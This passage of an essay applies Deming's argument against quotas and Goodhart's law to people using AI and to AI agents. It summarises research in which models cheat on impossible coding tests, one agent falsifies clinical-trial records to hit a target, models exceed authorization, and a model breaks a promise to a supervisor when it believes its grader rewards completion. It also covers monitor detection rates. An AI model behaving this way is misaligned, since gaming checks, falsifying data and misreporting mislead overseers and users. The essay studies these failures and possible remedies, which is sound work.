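- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own exploit the proxy, as in the (possibly invented) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

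Amazon's use of product page counts is an example of a causal failure. More pages had seemed a fair sign of better selection, but adding pages directly added little that customers wanted.

Most of Deming's examples of distortion are adversarial. The manager who ships everything on the last day of the quarter and the frightened employee who reports what the boss would like to see both want a good figure for their own reasons. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with Campbell's law in particular, and on this subject Deming was much closer to Campbell than to Goodhart. Christine, the telephone clerk with a quota of 25 calls an hour, could also illustrate the extremal variant. At a comfortable pace, a clerk who answers more calls probably helps more people, but beyond some point she can answer more only by cutting callers short.

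Deming's unknown and unknowable figures help explain why there is a gap between proxy and goal, rather than adding a fifth variant of Goodhart's law, since a score can include only what somebody can measure.

The regressional variant has the closest connection with Deming's statistics. Suppose that a worker's measured result M is the sum of V, the worker's own lasting contribution, and random noise that averages zero and is independent of V. A manager who sees M and wants to estimate V should expect

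V = average + [var(V) / (var(V) + var(noise))] × (M − average)

where "var" is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the covariance of V and M, which is just var(V) because the noise is unrelated to V, divided by the variance of M. The estimate is exact if V and the noise both follow the bell curve, and otherwise it is the best that a straight line can do.

If var(V) is 4 in a sales team and the noise in one week's sales has a variance of 12, the fraction is 4/16, or a quarter, so someone who sold 8 more than average this week is probably only about 2 better than average. Averaging over twelve weeks cuts the noise variance to 1 and raises the fraction to 4/5, so the manager can then place considerable trust in the ranking.

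In the limiting case of the bead workers, who do not differ at all, var(V) and the fraction are both zero, however many days of results the foreman averages. Deming could therefore expect no improvement when he dismissed the three workers with the most red beads and kept the rest. At Safelite the installers did differ, and the company gained from keeping the fast ones. The formula shows how much a manager needs to know about the noise before a ranking means anything, but it is not an argument against ranking people in general. The control chart is also a way to learn about the noise.

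### Where the arguments part

The formula covers the foreman's dismissals, but not his quota. The quota fails because workers have no way to draw fewer red beads. That failure is not an example of Goodhart's law, because the quota doesn't make a good measure worse. The inspectors' count shows exactly what the customer will get, and it is just as accurate after the foreman sets a quota as before. As a measure of the workers' merit, the count was already useless before he set one.

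Davies argues in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that Goodhart's law applies only to proxies. If the aim is to eliminate smallpox, the number of smallpox cases is a very good target. On this reading, the remedy for Goodhart's problem is to target the thing itself, as central banks have done by moving from the money supply to inflation. Deming's point is that even a perfect measure gives people no means of improving what it measures. The foreman was already targeting the thing itself, and it didn't help him.

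Deming also had objections to targets that would apply even if the measure were perfect and the workers capable. In his 1989 paper, which Backaitis and Rosen include, he argues that work standards "rob people of pride of workmanship" and that competition for ratings destroys cooperation. He adds that rewarding someone for an act done out of sheer pleasure kills the wish to repeat it: "He will never do it again." That is too strong as a general rule, since Safelite's installers did not lose interest in fitting windows. But his objection is about what targets do to people, whereas Goodhart's law is only about what happens to the measure.

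The harm to cooperation fits Goodhart's law more easily than the harm to pride does. If each department's profit is used as a proxy for the company's, departments that raise their own profits at one another's expense are exploiting that proxy. Here too Ridgway was earlier, reporting lower morale and antagonism between crews under an Air Force scheme that combined several measures into one score. Pride fits less well because Deming valued it partly for its own sake. He wanted people to have "joy in work," and he would have considered a target that took that away bad even if output did not fall.

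Deming came closest to Goodhart's law when he complained, in the same 1989 paper, that quotas spoil production data. In that case, a measure does lose its value by becoming a target. But Deming was concerned about managers losing a source of information, while Goodhart was concerned about policymakers losing a means of steering the economy.

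## Applying Deming's argument to AI systems

People who write about AI and metrics usually cite Goodhart, often Strathern and sometimes Campbell, but seldom Deming. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) credited the law to Goodhart and used Strathern's wording. They warned that people game metrics and that relying on metrics favors the short term, and they described the English waiting-time case from Bevan and Hood. One of their headings, "We can't measure the things that matter most," is close to Deming's view, but their reference list includes neither him nor Campbell.

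Newer work looks similar. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) connects the law with Strathern, Campbell and the economist Robert Lucas. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, draws on Goodhart and the management theorist Chris Argyris. Even the two benchmarks that come closest to testing Deming's claims about unreachable goals cite neither Deming nor Goodhart.

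When writers on AI do cite Deming, they may use a different argument. *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, posted on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium by the end of April 2026, applies his third point, "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." Its author argues that evaluations, output filters and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) only catch defects that training has already produced. The author would rather correct the model's internal states, and promotes ATLAS, a product from the author's own team that is meant to do this. The post gives no test results for ATLAS and does not discuss quotas. It also treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as inspection, which seems wrong, because that method uses people's ratings to change the model, while an inspector at the end of a production line only sorts finished goods.

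### A quota of 200 queries

Deming's argument about quotas applies most directly to AI when the workers are people. Gong, Li and Pu describe a Chinese maker of cardiovascular devices with nearly 9,000 employees, which they call MedTech Corp. The company introduced an AI assistant that could draft a market research report in minutes, but hardly anyone used it. On March 31, 2025, the chief executive's office ordered everyone outside the production line to make at least 200 queries a month, or about nine per working day. Anyone who fell below 180 would get a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan for falling short again.

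A large share of employees then recorded exactly 200 queries, although the penalties began only below 180. They made few queries early in the month and rushed to catch up at the end. Some asked the same question over and over. After complaints about the time this took, the company cut the quota to 100 in July. Employees then clustered at 100, and the month-end rush eased. They made fewer queries in total, but a smaller share were repeats and more of them concerned actual work.

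Among the company's salespeople, those who made more queries overall tended to sell less, while those who made more work-relevant queries tended to sell more. Gong and colleagues think salespeople lost selling time by making queries just to raise their count. But these are only correlations. A salesperson with few customers may have more time to type queries, and a good salesperson may ask better questions.

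Deming would have pointed out that the company had set a figure without giving people a method. Defenders of targets could reply that the quota got people to open a tool they had been ignoring. The improvement after July fits Deming's view that a less demanding figure produces less faking, but by then employees had also had three more months to find uses for the assistant. Anyone could meet the quota by typing 200 questions, but many employees probably couldn't find 200 useful ones.

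### Goals that AI agents cannot reach

Deming expected distortion and faking especially where the system cannot deliver the goal. Researchers can test this more easily on AI agents than on employees, because they can give the same agent hundreds of impossible tasks. In AI, faking is called reward hacking, which means that a system scores well on its training or test measure without doing what the measure is meant to assess.

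In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks with automatic tests and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. They either changed one expected answer or added a second test that contradicted the first, so that no program could legitimately pass both. They told the models to follow the written instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating.

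OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the realistic software tasks with one changed answer and on 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of the shorter, self-contained problems with one changed answer. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, were the newest models in the study.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under the loosest instructions, which told it to "pass all tests," and 1 percent under the strictest. Deleting that demand without replacing it still left GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 cheating more than 85 percent of the time. The models could still see which tests they had failed, so in practice they still had the target. Cheating fell when the instructions covered what to do about a bad test, which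 resembles Deming's insistence on replacing the quota rather than merely removing it.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) uses situations closer to those in Deming's offices and factories. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a job, rules to follow and a performance indicator that conflicts with the rules. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database are eligible. One model falsified the records of the other 25, on the grounds that their lab results were probably data entry errors.

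In the May 2026 version of the benchmark, Li and colleagues tested 12 models. The share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for xAI's Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 43.8 percent. Most of the models could recognize the problem afterwards. When Grok 4.20 judged its own 49 bad runs, it rated 46 of them unethical. The scenarios are artificial and other AI models did the scoring, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

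Each scenario had one version that demanded the result ("we must ensure...") and another that only made clear that a lot depended on it. Across all the models, agents broke the rules in 34 percent of the paired runs with the demand and 29 percent of those without it. Softening a target evidently doesn't help much if the agent can still see that success depends on the number.

These results show that models often fake when they cannot reach a goal honestly. They are weaker evidence that models fake most often when a goal is out of reach, because neither benchmark measures how often the same models cheat on comparable goals they could reach. Zhong and colleagues also found some cheating on the original, solvable tasks. Allowing further attempts after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent, which supports Deming a little.

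Other findings complicate his prediction. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, perhaps because even a fake solution requires some understanding of the program. Faking seems to depend on opportunity as well as pressure. Cheating also varied with the setting. In two of Li and colleagues' scenarios, agents checked whether experimental data met a statistical threshold. They cheated in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission and 4.5 percent when preparing a grant renewal. An unreachable goal is also not enough by itself to produce faking. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) includes a control case in which an agent under low pressure learned that its task was infeasible and properly refused.

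Cheating also spoils the measurements, much as Deming said quotas spoil production data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

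The next model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did much better on a related test that used difficult or impossible tasks to tempt models to go beyond what they were authorized to do. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Still, the fall from 48 percent to zero makes it hard to argue that faking is an unavoidable response to an impossible goal.

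### Training toward the grader

All of these tests take place after training. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or another AI model. Developers hope the model will learn to do the tasks well, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

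Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred a certain coding style and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The measure is

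grader gap = (use of the style when only the grader prefers it) − (use of the style when only the other party prefers it)

A copy that uses the style 70 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second has a gap of 40 percentage points. A gap near zero means the model favors neither party.

The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The average gap grew over training. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general.

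They then used the method to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports that a late version of the model broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

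The researchers call this tendency reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model can hack from a narrow habit, without any concept of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior. The two do seem to occur together. In an open model that other researchers had trained to hack, the gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

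An obvious comparison is Deming's frightened employee, who reports what the boss wants to see. But o3 is now an old model, and companies add safety training before release, so the result shows what reinforcement learning can do, not how current products behave.

### How far the comparison holds

The best argument for the analogy is that a model, like Deming's workers, has little control over the conditions it works under. A model given contradictory tests is like Deming's painter with the defective canvas. It didn't write the tests or choose its tools, and it usually can't renegotiate the task. The developer can change all of these, much as management could have replaced the beads. The failures also look alike, since the clinical trial agent distorted the data, in Joiner's terms, as a plant manager might.

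The analogy is weakest during training. Deming argued that a goal does nothing to a stable system, but in reinforcement learning the algorithm uses the score to change the model. His argument fits a model better once its training is over. Demanding a higher score then cannot give the model a new ability, although it may make the model work longer or cheat.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* goes further, claiming that a model adapts directly to an evaluation, whereas people often ignore even obvious ways to game a measure. This is roughly true of the grader used in training, but less true of a published benchmark, which shapes a model only if developers train on it or use it to choose between versions. Those developers are people under pressure to reach a number, so Deming's argument applies to them without analogy.

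Training can also select much more strictly than any manager. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume, as in the formula for estimating a worker's contribution, that a measure M equals the true goal G plus an independent error. They examine whether M and G are still correlated among the options with the highest M. If the goal and the error both follow the bell curve, the correlation fades very slowly as selection tightens. If extreme errors are common enough, it turns negative, and pushing M higher does harm, whereas keeping the luckiest bead workers was useless but did not add any red beads. Their rule of thumb for such errors is to keep at least a share of √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. Even a correlation of 0.99 gives 14 percent, so choosing only the top 1 percent would be too selective.

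Fear and pride have no clear counterpart in a model. Deming expected so much from removing quotas because he thought that people arrive at work wanting to do it well and that bad management takes this desire away. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that a model would do better work if developers stopped scoring it. Models may have picked up some human reactions to pressure from their training text, and Li and colleagues suggest that they reproduce human deception in this way. But fear isn't needed to explain Højmark and colleagues' measurements, since reinforcement learning can favor pleasing the grader because doing so scores well.

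### What could replace "eliminate the quota"

Developers cannot follow point 11 literally, because reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward. Thomas and Uminsky observe that "deep learning is a process in which a measure is the target." They recommend using several metrics and combining them with qualitative accounts and the views of the people affected. This approach may help people decide whether to use a system, but a training algorithm still needs the metrics combined into one number. Developers therefore face the question Ridgway raised, of how much of one metric is worth giving up for another.

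Safelite may be a more useful model here than Deming, because it kept the incentive but held installers responsible for bad work. The nearest equivalent in AI is a grader that catches bad work. Zhong and colleagues found that this is difficult. AI monitors detected 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on their short problems, but only 42 to 65 percent on the realistic software tasks. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but also somewhat reduced performance on solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests preserved more of the performance but stopped only some of the cheating. OpenAI partly credits GPT-6 Astra's better behavior to changes in grading and training data, but does not separate their effects.

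The remedy closest to Deming's advice to drive out fear is to give models an honest alternative to cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate on the realistic tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Performance on the solvable tasks dropped relatively little.

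Building the same option into training creates an incentive problem. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a solution that passes and 0 for one that fails, and it misses 40 percent of fakes. Faking a solution to an impossible task then earns 0.4 points on average, so reporting that the task is impossible must earn more than 0.4 to be the better choice. But if every such report earns 0.5, the model also scores higher by giving up on any solvable task where its chance of success is below one half. Developers could avoid this by including tasks they know to be impossible and rewarding the report only on those. They could also penalize detected fakes, provided the grader rarely mistakes honest work for cheating. Li and colleagues similarly recommend training on cases where the rules conflict with the performance indicator, and favoring the rules.

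Højmark and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this remedy. A model might learn only that this grader rewards honest reports, and stop making them when it believes another grader rewards finished work. Researchers could use the same method to check for this by giving two copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about the grader and comparing how often each admits that a task is impossible.
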